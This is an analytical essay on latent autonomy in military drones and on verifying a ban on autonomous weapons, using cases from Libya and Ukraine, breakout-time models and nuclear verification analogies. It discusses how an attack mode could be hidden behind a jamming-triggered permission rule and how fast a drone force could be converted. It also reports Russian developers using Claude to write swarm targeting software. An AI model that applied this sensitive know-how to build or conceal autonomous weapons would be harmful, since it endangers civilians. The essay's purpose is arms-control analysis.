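A drone with terminal guidance can hit its target after the radio link fails, but it is still a supervised weapon because a person chose the target. To be fully autonomous, it would also have to choose the target itself. Software that recognises possible targets is already routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS. If a drone has both functions, a programmer might only need to make it lock onto the best match instead of waiting for the pilot. If it has only terminal guidance, someone would have to install the recognition software as well. Both possibilities are inferences from what the drones can do. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that in large-scale use, machine vision has so far locked on only after an operator has chosen the target.

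Anthropic's tests give some idea of how hard terminal guidance is by itself. AI models wrote the flight code for a simulated quadcopter that began each attack about 100 metres up and 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle. A box marked the vehicle in the first camera frame, and the code then had to track the vehicle. Each model could launch 12 times per trial and revise its code between launches. Claude Opus 5, the most successful model, hit a conspicuously coloured parked car on 80% of launches. Its hit rate fell to 47% when the car was moving and 8% when its colour blended into the background. No model consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around them.

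These models started almost from scratch, so an army with working guidance software would be well ahead of them. But every simulated attack began with the target already marked, so the results do not show how well software would choose a target, which is the step a supervised drone still leaves to its operator.

Drones without a suitable computer need new hardware before software can make them autonomous. Ukrainian investigators have found the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, in several kinds of Russian weapon. That price alone would probably not stop a state from converting many drones.

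Updates to existing drones could be faster. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako writes that military institutions are unprepared for a weapon that gains major new capabilities from an update or a new sensor "a week later". He uses the week as an illustration and names no fleet that has changed that quickly.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020 the Tripoli government in Libya, with Turkish support, began an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys and "remotely engaged" them. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack quadcopter. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between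 operator and munition.

The panel attributed no deaths to the Kargu-2, although many people read this passage as the first report of a machine killing someone on its own decision. The panel's use of "or" leaves unclear which weapons made any particular attack. The "significant casualties" it mentions in the next paragraph appear to be losses of Haftar's air-defence systems. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

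The panel gave little technical detail. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* points out that if the drones only locked onto objects in their video and followed them, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles. It adds that people on the ground could hardly have known whether an operator was connected.

The Kargu-2's maker, STM, and the Turkish government denied that the drone attacks autonomously. The EurAsian Times reported that Guleryuz, speaking for STM, said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes Ismail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, as saying, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field," though he insisted that Turkey attacks only targets it has fully identified. His remark comes close to an official statement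 of latent autonomy, but he did not say whether the drone already had a dormant autonomous mode or whether STM would have to install one.

### The ten-drone test near Bakhmut

The clearest reported case of a dormant mode on an attack drone became public on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had tested ten quadcopters at the front near Chasiv Yar in 2024 with a "Terminator mode" switched on. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying "everything it sees will be killed" and reports that the drones searched for targets and attacked with no radio link or video.

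Nobody could watch the attack, but pilots who flew other drones over the area afterwards concluded that the ten drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Other weapons might have caused some of that damage, because that part of the front was heavily contested. The story comes from one man, who supplies drone technology, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The government has a reason to stay silent, because Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. Officials at the same press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

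Later writers have dropped some of this uncertainty. In November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) wrote in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the swarm had killed "at least two combatants".

If Kokhanovskyy is right, soldiers made these drones fully autonomous just by choosing a mode before launch. His account leaves unclear how many other drones had the mode. It also gives no reason to think the mode was especially effective, since ten drones reportedly hit about two soldiers and a truck, and the army did not repeat the test. One academic told New Scientist that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop.

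### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The drones were Molniyas, which resemble small model aeroplanes. Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. According to Meduza's summary, the drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

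The investigators also found Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so they could read its code and see what kinds of target its makers had trained it to recognise. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it chose a final target, such as a propane tank, by itself. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians who were sheltering.

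This evidence is much stronger than that from Libya or Bakhmut because it includes hardware and code, but all of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. They showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, each with its Nvidia computer still inside, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people.

Even if this account is accurate, it is debatable whether the drone selected its target. People selected the petrol station, so if that was the target, the drone chose only where to hit it. If the target was the tank, the drone selected it and the operators had chosen only a category. CSIS would probably not count this as complete autonomy, because its standard requires a drone to plan its own route, find and identify a target and choose how to strike it. CSIS says that no one has fielded a drone with that end-to-end autonomy and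 that Russia's V2U has come closest, but it writes elsewhere in the same paper that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas, so nobody could have supervised them after launch, and they did not need to be converted to autonomous fire. They are better evidence for the hardware route, since they suggest that a cheap computer can do the pilot's job in a simple airframe. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukrainian forces are also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

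### Russian developers and AI-written software

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had banned a group in Russia that was using Claude to write software for a swarm of FPV attack drones. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the group as probably a small team of freelancers, not a state organisation. The project, which the developers called "DronDoc" or "Serafim", began in mid-May 2026. Anthropic had stopped the reported activity by the end of August, so the group had Claude's help for at most three and a half months.

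The developers designed the swarm to kill without a human order. Software on each drone could select targets, including a class labelled "person", and command the drone to detonate. A small language model chose between attacking, observing and returning to base, and the drones pooled information in a shared memory. The developers trained the image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine, divided targets into "enemy" and "friendly", and put Russian equipment on a list of things not to attack.

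Anthropic does not report that any of these drones flew. The developers tested their code in simulation and loaded low-level software onto real circuit boards. They also claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry and two state technology funds, a claim Anthropic could not verify. No one else appears to have published an independent account of the project.

The case still matters for latent autonomy because similar software could be installed on supervised drones that already have a camera and a capable computer. This is an inference, since Anthropic describes only a new swarm. AI may also be making such software easier to write. In an interview carried by Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that models had become better at improving drone and missile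 software over the previous year. A banned group could switch to a model it can download and run itself, though that model might perform worse. In Anthropic's drone simulation, the downloadable Chinese model Kimi K3 hit the vehicle on 1.6% of all launches, compared with 20% for Opus 5.

A state can also steal the software. Anthropic says another group stole a complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. Theft would let a state skip some of the development that Gubrud and Altmann expected to be hard to hide.

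### Permissions that change in flight

Some weapons may not need an update or a switch to change from supervised to autonomous fire. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a weapon's "permission state" as the set of actions its software may take without new human input, which can change during a mission.

Oktenli gives the example of a circling munition that a commander has approved to attack within certain limits. When it loses its radio link and jamming degrades its sensors, well-designed software withdraws its permission to attack but still lets it navigate, track a target or return. If the software restores full permission as soon as the link flickers back, an enemy could use short bursts of jamming to switch the weapon in and out of its attack mode. He therefore wants permissions to lapse immediately but return only after sustained good data, independent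 confirmation or new input from an operator.

Oktenli is concerned with keeping weapons under control, but the same mechanism could hide autonomy. A programmer could write a rule that grants permission to attack when the link fails, instead of withdrawing it. The weapon would wait for a human order in every demonstration with a working radio, but attack without an order when jammed. An inspector who saw the operator's confirmation button work would learn nothing about that rule. To exclude the possibility, the inspector would need to know every condition that changes what the weapon may do, including the loss of a signal, the time and the weapon's location. No source describes a real weapon with such a rule.

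### Where the deciding software sits

The software that makes the decisions may run on the weapon, at the control station or in a network that assigns targets to many weapons. The table sorts the weapons by what it would take to make each one fully autonomous. The sorting is an inference from the public evidence.

| Weapon | What would make it fully autonomous | Where the deciding software sits |
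|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Selecting automatic mode, then leaving it unwatched | On the gun mount |
| Aegis and Patriot | Selecting automatic mode, then leaving it unwatched | In the ship's computers or the ground control station |
| Super aEgis II | Releasing the safety and selecting autonomous fire, then leaving it unwatched | In the turret or the console; the specification does not show which |
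| Harop | Selecting autonomous mode | On the weapon |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut | Selecting "Terminator mode" | On the drone |
| Kargu-2 | Turning on a dormant mode or installing one | On the drone |
| FPV drones with terminal guidance | Letting software choose the target | On the drone or in a targeting network |
| Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia | Nothing, if the Ukrainian account is right | On the drone, with a destination loaded before launch |

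If the software is on the weapon, an inspector has to examine the program, its settings and the trained model that determines what counts as a target. The inspector also needs the mission data, because the same Molniya could attack a fuel depot or a block of flats, depending on the destination its operators enter. Even all of this may not be enough, since UNIDIR warns that studying a weapon's insides will not always reveal what it can do.

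If a weapon is operated from a control station, the software that makes it autonomous can run there instead of on the weapon. The Super aEgis II takes commands over a cable, and if the turret fires on any valid command, a program may be able to fire it just as a person would. An inspector would then have to examine the console and everything else that can send commands to the gun. Altering one console could also make every gun connected to it autonomous.

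Targeting networks extend this to whole forces. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod, and its drone units already use another system, Glaz/Groza. In March 2026 the Pentagon made its own targeting software, Maven Smart System, a formal programme.

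People still make the decisions in these networks. Maven's software finds possible targets and humans decide what to do about them, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. CSIS says a typical strike by one FPV drone involves three to six people, including a commander who orders the attack. But CSIS expects this kind of software to select and engage targets without an operator soon.

Since the drones might contain nothing forbidden, an inspector would have to find out whether the network can send an attack order without a person's approval. That would mean examining servers, user accounts and the rules for issuing orders. Those servers also hold the army's intelligence and the positions of its units, so a government would probably resist inspection of them more than inspection of a drone. Finding the software would prove little, because armies also need it for legal tasks such as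 keeping their drones from colliding.

If the software that chooses targets runs elsewhere on a network, jamming can stop its orders from reaching the drones. A state that wants its drones to choose new targets while jammed has to put that software on board, where an inspector could at least look for it.

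## How long would a supervised force need to become autonomous?

The time needed depends mostly on how much of the work a state has already done. A state starting from nothing has to write or adapt the software, test it, install it across the force, and prepare crews and orders, while one whose weapons have a dormant autonomous mode only has to give the order. The estimate in this section is an inference about a hypothetical drone force. The method has a precedent in the IAEA's acquisition path analysis, in which analysts list the steps by which a state could obtain enough material for one nuclear bomb, without judging whether it intends to take them.

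### From software to orders

If each stage begins when the previous one ends, the breakout time in days is

B = W + T + N/r + C

W is the time needed to write the software, T the time to test it, and C the time to prepare crews and orders. N is the number of drones the state needs, and r is the number it can convert per day. A stage that the state has already finished counts as zero. The real time may be shorter than the sum because stages can overlap, as when crews train while engineers are still testing.

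Reported development times for such weapons range from days to years. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia began to develop autonomous guidance in 2023, and that some of its designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's soldiers cracked problem US chased for 30 years*, describes an armed ground robot, dropped behind Russian lines by a drone, that Ukrainian soldiers took from idea to combat in 10 days. Neither case involved converting an existing supervised force. Russia's three years include new hardware and a lot of trial and error, and the 10 days cover a new robot's development up to its first use in combat, not the production of a fleet. A state that already had software for recognising targets and steering drones into them would have less software left to write than Russia did in 2023.

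The Pentagon's rules list testing tasks but give no timetable. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) explain in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required rigorous checks of an autonomous weapon's hardware and software, followed by realistic tests during development and in operational conditions. A state in a hurry could skip much of this testing and accept more failures. Sagan made the same objection to estimates of bomb-building time that assumed American standards.

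Installation time depends on how the drones take updates. If technicians have to plug in every drone, a state can speed up the work by assigning more technicians. If the drones accept updates over a network, a state could convert the whole force in the time it takes to send a file and confirm that it arrived. An army that uses up its drones quickly may not need to convert any, because their replacements could leave the factory with the new software. Factories making 200,000 drones a month, the low end of Ukraine's use, would turn out 2,000 autonomous drones in about seven hours, provided that the drones had suitable computers.

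Crews and commanders also need preparation. The directive required the armed forces to establish training, doctrine and tactics alongside the testing. Before a fully autonomous attack, commanders would at least have to decide where the drones may find and attack targets, keep their own troops out of that area and settle who may give the order. In an army at war, this stage might take days, because existing drone units already know how to launch drones and plan missions. A state does not need a new command to change how those units attack, and creating one takes much longer. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo setting its deadlines came two months later and that the Pentagon wants the command to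 begin operating by October 2027.

### How many drones are enough?

A breakout estimate must specify how many converted drones count as a breakout, since one is too few to matter. Nuclear inspectors use a fixed benchmark, roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb. No comparable number exists for drones, and no single number would suit every war. In Ukraine, 2,000 drones are less than a day's supply. Against a country that was not expecting an attack, 500 might be enough to destroy its air-defence radars in one night.

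Gubrud and Altmann expected the most important autonomous weapons to be those designed to attack major weapon systems, perhaps in swarms. That suggests setting the threshold by what a force could destroy, in which case the number of drones depends on how well the software works. An attacker that needs 200 hits would need 250 drones at the 80% hit rate that Claude Opus 5's code achieved against a conspicuous parked car in Anthropic's simulation, but 2,500 at the 8% rate it achieved against a car that blended into the background. A state that cuts testing short may therefore have to convert more drones, which would take up some of the time it saved.

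The choice of threshold is also political. The foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification notes that total certainty is impossible, so governments must ask what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. It also notes that arguments about verification often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all. An opponent of a ban on autonomous weapons could make it look impossible to verify by insisting on a very low threshold, and a supporter could do the reverse.

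### An invented force of 2,000 drones

Heinonen's condition for the Iran deal also serves as the test for a ban on autonomous weapons:

breakout time > detection time + response time

Suppose a state has 2,000 supervised drones with cameras and capable onboard computers, and its crews are ready. If the drones have a dormant autonomous mode, the state needs an hour to send the order and change the setting. If it has finished software in storage, technicians can install it on 200 drones a day. If the software is written but untested, testing takes 180 days. The table compares these cases with several kinds of monitoring. All the figures are invented.

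| Starting point and monitoring | Drones needed | Breakout time | Detection time | Response time | Enough warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant mode, continuous monitoring | 2,000 | 1 hour | 1 day | 7 days | No |
| Finished software, monthly inspection | 2,000 | 10 days | Up to 30 days | 7 days | No |
| Finished software, continuous monitoring | 2,000 | 10 days | 1 day | 7 days | Yes, by 2 days |
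| Finished software, continuous monitoring | 500 | 2.5 days | 1 day | 7 days | No |
| Untested software, quarterly inspection | 2,000 | At least 180 days | Up to 100 days | 60 days | Yes, by 20 days |

No inspection schedule helps against the dormant mode. Even if monitors noticed the change within a minute, other states would have 59 minutes to respond. They would have to rely on defences already in place, or on a treaty that had kept dormant modes off the drones.

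The two-day margin in the third row is fragile. The response takes effect eight days after conversion begins, when the state has already converted 1,600 drones. The monitoring is adequate only if 1,600 autonomous drones are too few to matter and 2,000 are enough, which is hard to believe of any real war. The margin also disappears if technicians work a quarter faster, at 250 drones a day. A government would have to build and install more centrifuges to speed up an enrichment dash by that much, but it might be able to speed up drone conversion just by cancelling some of the technicians' leave.

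The response times are also optimistic. In a paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the physicist Thomas Cochran argued that the IAEA's one-month detection goal for bomb-usable material leaves too little time for diplomatic pressure to work. He thought 7 to 10 days would be too short even for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the UN Security Council. A seven-day response to converted drones could only be military, such as dispersing aircraft or moving air defences.

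The 180-day case gives other states the most time, but only if inspectors come on schedule and recognise the testing. Cochran noted that the IAEA inspected less often than it aimed to because of limited resources and resistance from member countries. If inspections in the example slipped from every three months to every four, detection and response could together take 190 days, ten days longer than the testing. If inspectors missed the testing, the state would have finished software and could convert its force in 10 days instead of 180.

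A state could also convert its drones slowly. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes enough nuclear material for a bomb all at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. If technicians changed the software on ten drones a week during routine maintenance, converting 500 drones would take almost a year. That is a long breakout time, but detection might take even longer because each conversion would look like a repair.

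### Deterrence does not need certain detection

The inequality sets a demanding standard because it uses the longest time a violation could go unnoticed. A weaker chance of detection might still discourage a state from trying. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works this out for a different agreement, a pause in the development of frontier AI by two rival countries. A country that keeps the agreement gets a payoff of 2.5 in Gan's example. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time, and 1.0 if the rival catches it and resumes its own development. If p is the probability of being caught in time, cheating stops being worthwhile when

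2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

which gives p ≥ 0.32. Monitors therefore need only about a one-in-three chance of catching the cheat in time. But a country that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Extending this analysis to the drones is an inference. Monitors would have to notice a conversion at least seven days before it finishes, to leave time for the response. If conversion takes 10 days, they have three days to notice it. With Gan's payoffs, a 32% chance of noticing in that time would be enough to deter the state. With 500 drones and a conversion time of 2.5 days, no monitoring would deter it, because the response would come too late even if monitors noticed at once.

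Gan's payoffs are illustrative, and a state would probably be much more tempted to cheat just before a war. If undetected cheating were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the necessary probability of detection would rise to 83%. Imperfect monitoring therefore seems more useful for keeping a peacetime ban stable than for stopping a state that has already decided to attack.

### Would trials give a programme away?

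The case for a long breakout time rests largely on Gubrud and Altmann's argument that large-scale trials would be hard to conceal, especially if a treaty clearly banned them. Their proposed treaty would also make soldiers and citizens responsible for refusing to take part in violations and for reporting them, so everyone who worked at a test range would be a possible informant.

Trials of a large swarm might also look unusual to outside observers. Altmann suggests two warning signs to look for after a battle: reactions too fast for a person, and more independent groups of drones than the available operators could control. Observers at a military exercise could look for the same signs. A state could hide them by testing in small groups or in places that observers cannot visit.

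Simulation lets a state do much of the work indoors, where outsiders cannot see it. The Russian freelancers whom Anthropic banned tested their swarm software in simulation. But a simulator can reproduce only the conditions its programmers thought to include, so a state would still need some live flights.

A state might need only a few more test flights before it could trust a supervised force to operate autonomously. If software makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 300 perfect trials would put the error rate below 1%, and 3,000 would put it below 0.1%, provided that the trials resembled combat. A state that accepted the 1% limit could spread 300 flights over several weeks and pass them off as ordinary practice. Outsiders may not learn of such tests for some time, since the reported 2024 test of ten autonomous quadcopters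 near Bakhmut became public only in June 2026.

A state at war can test its weapons on the enemy. Kryzhanivska cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones that Russia used against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. Such drones are more effective at night. Luzghin thinks that Russia was partly using the city as a test range to calibrate the cameras and AI that guide drones in the last part of their flight, and that it used footage civilians had posted online to assess the damage. Russia may have had other reasons for attacking by day, but if Luzghin is right, a weapons test took place in public view and looked like an ordinary air raid.

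Lawful testing is a deeper problem, because a ban that permits weapons with a human in the loop would presumably also permit trials in which the software proposes a target and a person confirms or rejects it. Each trial records the camera image, the software's proposal, the person's decision and what the drone hit. Engineers can then calculate how often the software would have been right on its own. In the invented force, two proposals per drone would supply 4,000 comparisons without any autonomous attacks, more than the 3,000 needed in the calculation above.

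These records may miss targets that the software failed to detect, because it never sent them to an operator for review. They may also overstate the software's accuracy if operators approve its proposals without looking closely. The largest gap concerns jamming, which is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. When jamming cuts the link, operators cannot confirm the target or see the drone's sensor data. A state could fill part of this gap by flying unarmed drones through jamming and reviewing their onboard recordings afterwards. The legality of such flights would depend on whether a treaty covered targeting software on unarmed drones.

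Uranium enriched to just under 20% is a close nuclear parallel. It has peaceful uses, but enriching it that far takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. Similarly, a state could lawfully do much of the testing for an autonomous mode while improving its supervised drones. Nuclear inspectors check uranium more often if it is enriched to 20% or above, because a state could turn it into bomb parts much sooner.

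It is not obvious where a ban on autonomous weapons would set such a boundary. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment from a sample, but no instrument can measure how much useful evidence a year of confirmed attacks has produced. That evidence might be nearly all a state needs for autonomous attacks on tanks in open country, but far too little for software to tell soldiers from civilians in a town. A treaty could still apply the same principle by requiring more frequent checks on forces whose software recommends targets.

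Enriched uranium keeps for decades, but test results for drones may not stay valid for long. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that Ukraine's military has warned it must innovate faster, including in AI and autonomous systems, to keep up. Software that passes its tests may fail within months against new jammers or camouflage. A state that stored an autonomous mode for years would therefore have to keep retesting it, and each round of live tests would give monitors another chance to notice.

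Gubrud and Altmann's claim is most convincing for a peacetime state that wants a large swarm to manoeuvre and attack without operators. It is much weaker for a state that is at war or already has thousands of drones recommending targets to people.

### How much time could AI coding agents save?

AI coding agents have made some large software projects much faster. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to port Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs with about 535,000 lines of code, to the programming language Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), by Engineer's Codex, describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

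AI agents are unusually well suited to rewriting programs because they can run the old and new versions on the same input, compare the results and correct their own mistakes within seconds. They can't test software that chooses targets in combat this way, because it has no older version that always gives the right answer.

The Pentagon still requires AI-written code to pass the same review and security testing as code written by hand. Its instruction on software development, which took effect on 8 September 2026, encourages the use of AI to deliver software faster but treats the resulting code as "unverified input" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to safety or security. If programmers produce code much faster under these rules, reviewers could become the bottleneck.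 A state rushing to convert its drones before a war might ignore such rules, but it would risk fielding weapons that hit its own troops.

Writing the software much faster may shorten the whole conversion only modestly. Suppose the invented state needs 90 days to write its software, 180 to test it and 10 to install it, for a total of 280. If AI agents cut the writing to 10 days, the total falls to 200. Making the writing nine times as fast therefore makes the whole conversion only 1.4 times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

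AI could shorten testing too, by building simulators, inventing difficult scenarios and sorting through flight recordings. But live trials need drones, test ranges, jamming equipment and the right weather. To test a classifier in snow, for example, engineers have to wait for snow or travel to it. Faster coding helps most when a trial exposes a fault, because engineers can fix it overnight and fly again the next day.

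How much this matters to a treaty depends on which stages outsiders can see. A state can write software in an ordinary office, so monitors may get no warning from that stage, however long it lasts. A state that had prepared its software years ahead would also gain little from faster coding when it decided to convert its force. AI agents would matter more to a state or armed group with few programmers, and to an army that had to update a stored autonomous mode because the enemy had changed its jammers.

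Faster tools could still make a treaty's inspection schedule obsolete. In Gan's example, growing computing power shortens the time a cheating country needs to catch up, from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months a year later. Monitors who take ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. The quarterly inspections of the invented drone force could fail in the same way. Detection and response could take up to 160 days under that schedule, so the 20-day margin would disappear if AI tools shortened the testing by one-ninth.

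## How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

The breakout inequality applies to any forbidden capability, but nuclear inspectors can count a scarce material and watch large plants, and software has no equivalent of either. The claims below about autonomous weapons are inferences, except those with a named source.

### From uranium to software

Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, so inspectors can measure a country's stock and check that none has gone missing. Autonomous drones have no ingredient like that. The most likely candidate is the onboard computer, but suitable ones such as the Jetson Orin are cheap, and companies buy them for ordinary robots. Inspectors could count whole drones instead. A cap on their number would limit the size of any autonomous force, but inspectors could not tell from a count how many of the drones are autonomous.

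The effort of copying differs even more. A country has to enrich more uranium for each bomb, and it must first build a plant to do so. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, counts eighteen countries that tried to develop centrifuge enrichment. Only seven succeeded, and they took fifteen years on average to reach a large-scale plant. Software that works on one drone will run on every drone with compatible hardware with almost no extra work, so monitors need to detect its development before it is finished. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, makes a similar point about limits on training large AI models. Detecting a forbidden training run provides "information, not a warning" if developers have already copied the finished model.

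Outsiders can often find a nuclear plant without knowing what it is for. In 1967, during negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a senior American official wrote that what went on inside such facilities was "usually impossible to determine without inspection", according to *Dual Use Deception*. Drone depots and test ranges pose the same problem, so the nuclear practice of inspecting declared sites also applies to them, but not to the writing of software, which programmers can do in any office.

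Outsiders can detect nuclear tests from far away because the tests shake the ground. But in early 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, as Daley recounts. Better seismometers can reduce uncertainty about seismic evidence, but no sensor can help establish whether a person or a program chose a drone's target if the flight and the explosion are identical in both cases.

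Building a bomb is also hard to reverse. South Africa is the only country that has fully dismantled nuclear weapons it built itself, and Fuhrmann compares breakout to a card that a country can play only once. But a state could make its drones autonomous for one night's attack and restore human supervision the next morning. Being able to undo the violation so easily might help to calm a crisis, but it would also make the violation easy to hide from an inspector who arrives a day later.

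Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons or write targeting software survives disarmament. In *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, Ford (2024), a former US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, calls truly irreversible nuclear disarmament an illusion because people would still know how to build a bomb, and concludes that some latency will always exist. Targeting software presents an added difficulty because a state could delete it and keep a backup.

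Finally, possessing nuclear weapons changes what other states dare to do even if the weapons are never used, which is why the NPT bars most countries from having them. By contrast, most objections to autonomous weapons concern their use, and an autonomous mode kills nobody unless someone turns it on. Rivals may still fear a dormant mode because they have to plan for its activation. A ban on use would therefore achieve more of its purpose for autonomous weapons than for nuclear ones, but it would not remove that fear.

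### Detection, disclosure and the dead zone

Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government plan an attack. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call these the detection and disclosure problems. In *Dual Use Deception*, they argue that the severity of each depends on a different feature of the technology.

Detection depends on distinguishability, which is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military and civilian versions of a technology look different, whether developers make them differently, whether owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to turn one into the other.

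How much an inspection discloses depends on the technology's integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Integration is high for cheap technologies with many uses, such as explosives, and low for expensive ones with few uses, such as nuclear reactors. Inspecting a highly integrated technology reveals more than the treaty requires. For example, checking one type of military drone might reveal the weak points of other types, or of unrelated equipment on the same base.

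The two features together give four combinations:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | "Permissive zone", with few obstacles: long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Disclosure is the main obstacle: warships, tanks, aircraft, drones before 2006 |
| **Low distinguishability** | Detection is the main obstacle: nuclear technology, long-range rockets before 1970 | "Dead zone", with both obstacles: cyber weapons, space technology since 1970, drones since 2006 |

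Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five changed category over time, which makes 29 episodes. By their own scoring, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. Of the five episodes in the dead zone, only biological weapons produced an agreement, which has no verification system.

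The pattern is consistent, but the same two researchers scored both the technologies and the outcomes, though with published criteria. Five episodes are also little evidence for a dead zone. The researchers count one of the five, motor vehicles, as strong support, even though their results mention no attempt to limit vehicles.

Technologies that changed category make a better test, because the governments involved stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still took off from open pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

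In space, by contrast, once spacecraft could approach and dock with each other, the same craft might repair a satellite or sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. During the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because the capability to attack satellites was "inherent in some systems developed for other missions". It added that inspections might reveal too much about American forces.

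Some scholars blame the failure of the anti-satellite talks on the collapse of US-Soviet relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the talks had already stalled by then, and that the same governments had signed a missile treaty that June. Of their cases, these talks look most like the problem of latent autonomy, because the dispute was over what else a permitted machine could do.

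Drones moved into the dead zone more recently. Until 2006 they were expensive and almost entirely military, and governments had agreed to restrict exports of the more capable ones, though the agreement included no inspections. That year the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence, and cheap civilian drones soon spread. The same drone could now, with a few modifications, help with disaster relief or drop munitions. States reached no new agreement, and by 2012 the main export-control regime covered only 7% of drone systems, according to the appendix to *Dual Use Deception*.

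### When both versions are military

The dead zone does not by itself rule out a ban on autonomous weapons. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether outsiders can tell a military drone from a civilian one, whereas a ban on autonomy raises the question of whether outsiders can tell a supervised armed drone from an autonomous one. Autonomy is also not among the 24 technologies. The appendix excludes anything that only improves a weapon, such as a guidance package, because such additions are neither weapons nor weapon platforms.

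Vaynman and Volpe adapted distinguishability from an older theory about telling offensive weapons from defensive ones. That theory compared military weapons with each other, so it is closer to what a treaty on autonomy needs. Their four attributes can still be applied to supervised and autonomous weapons, but these are harder to tell apart than civilian and armed drones. The two versions can share every part, and developers write and test most of the same software for both. Conversion may take an hour, which is probably less than it takes to arm a fleet of civilian drones. Only deployment helps to distinguish them, because a supervised force needs enough operators and working radio links.

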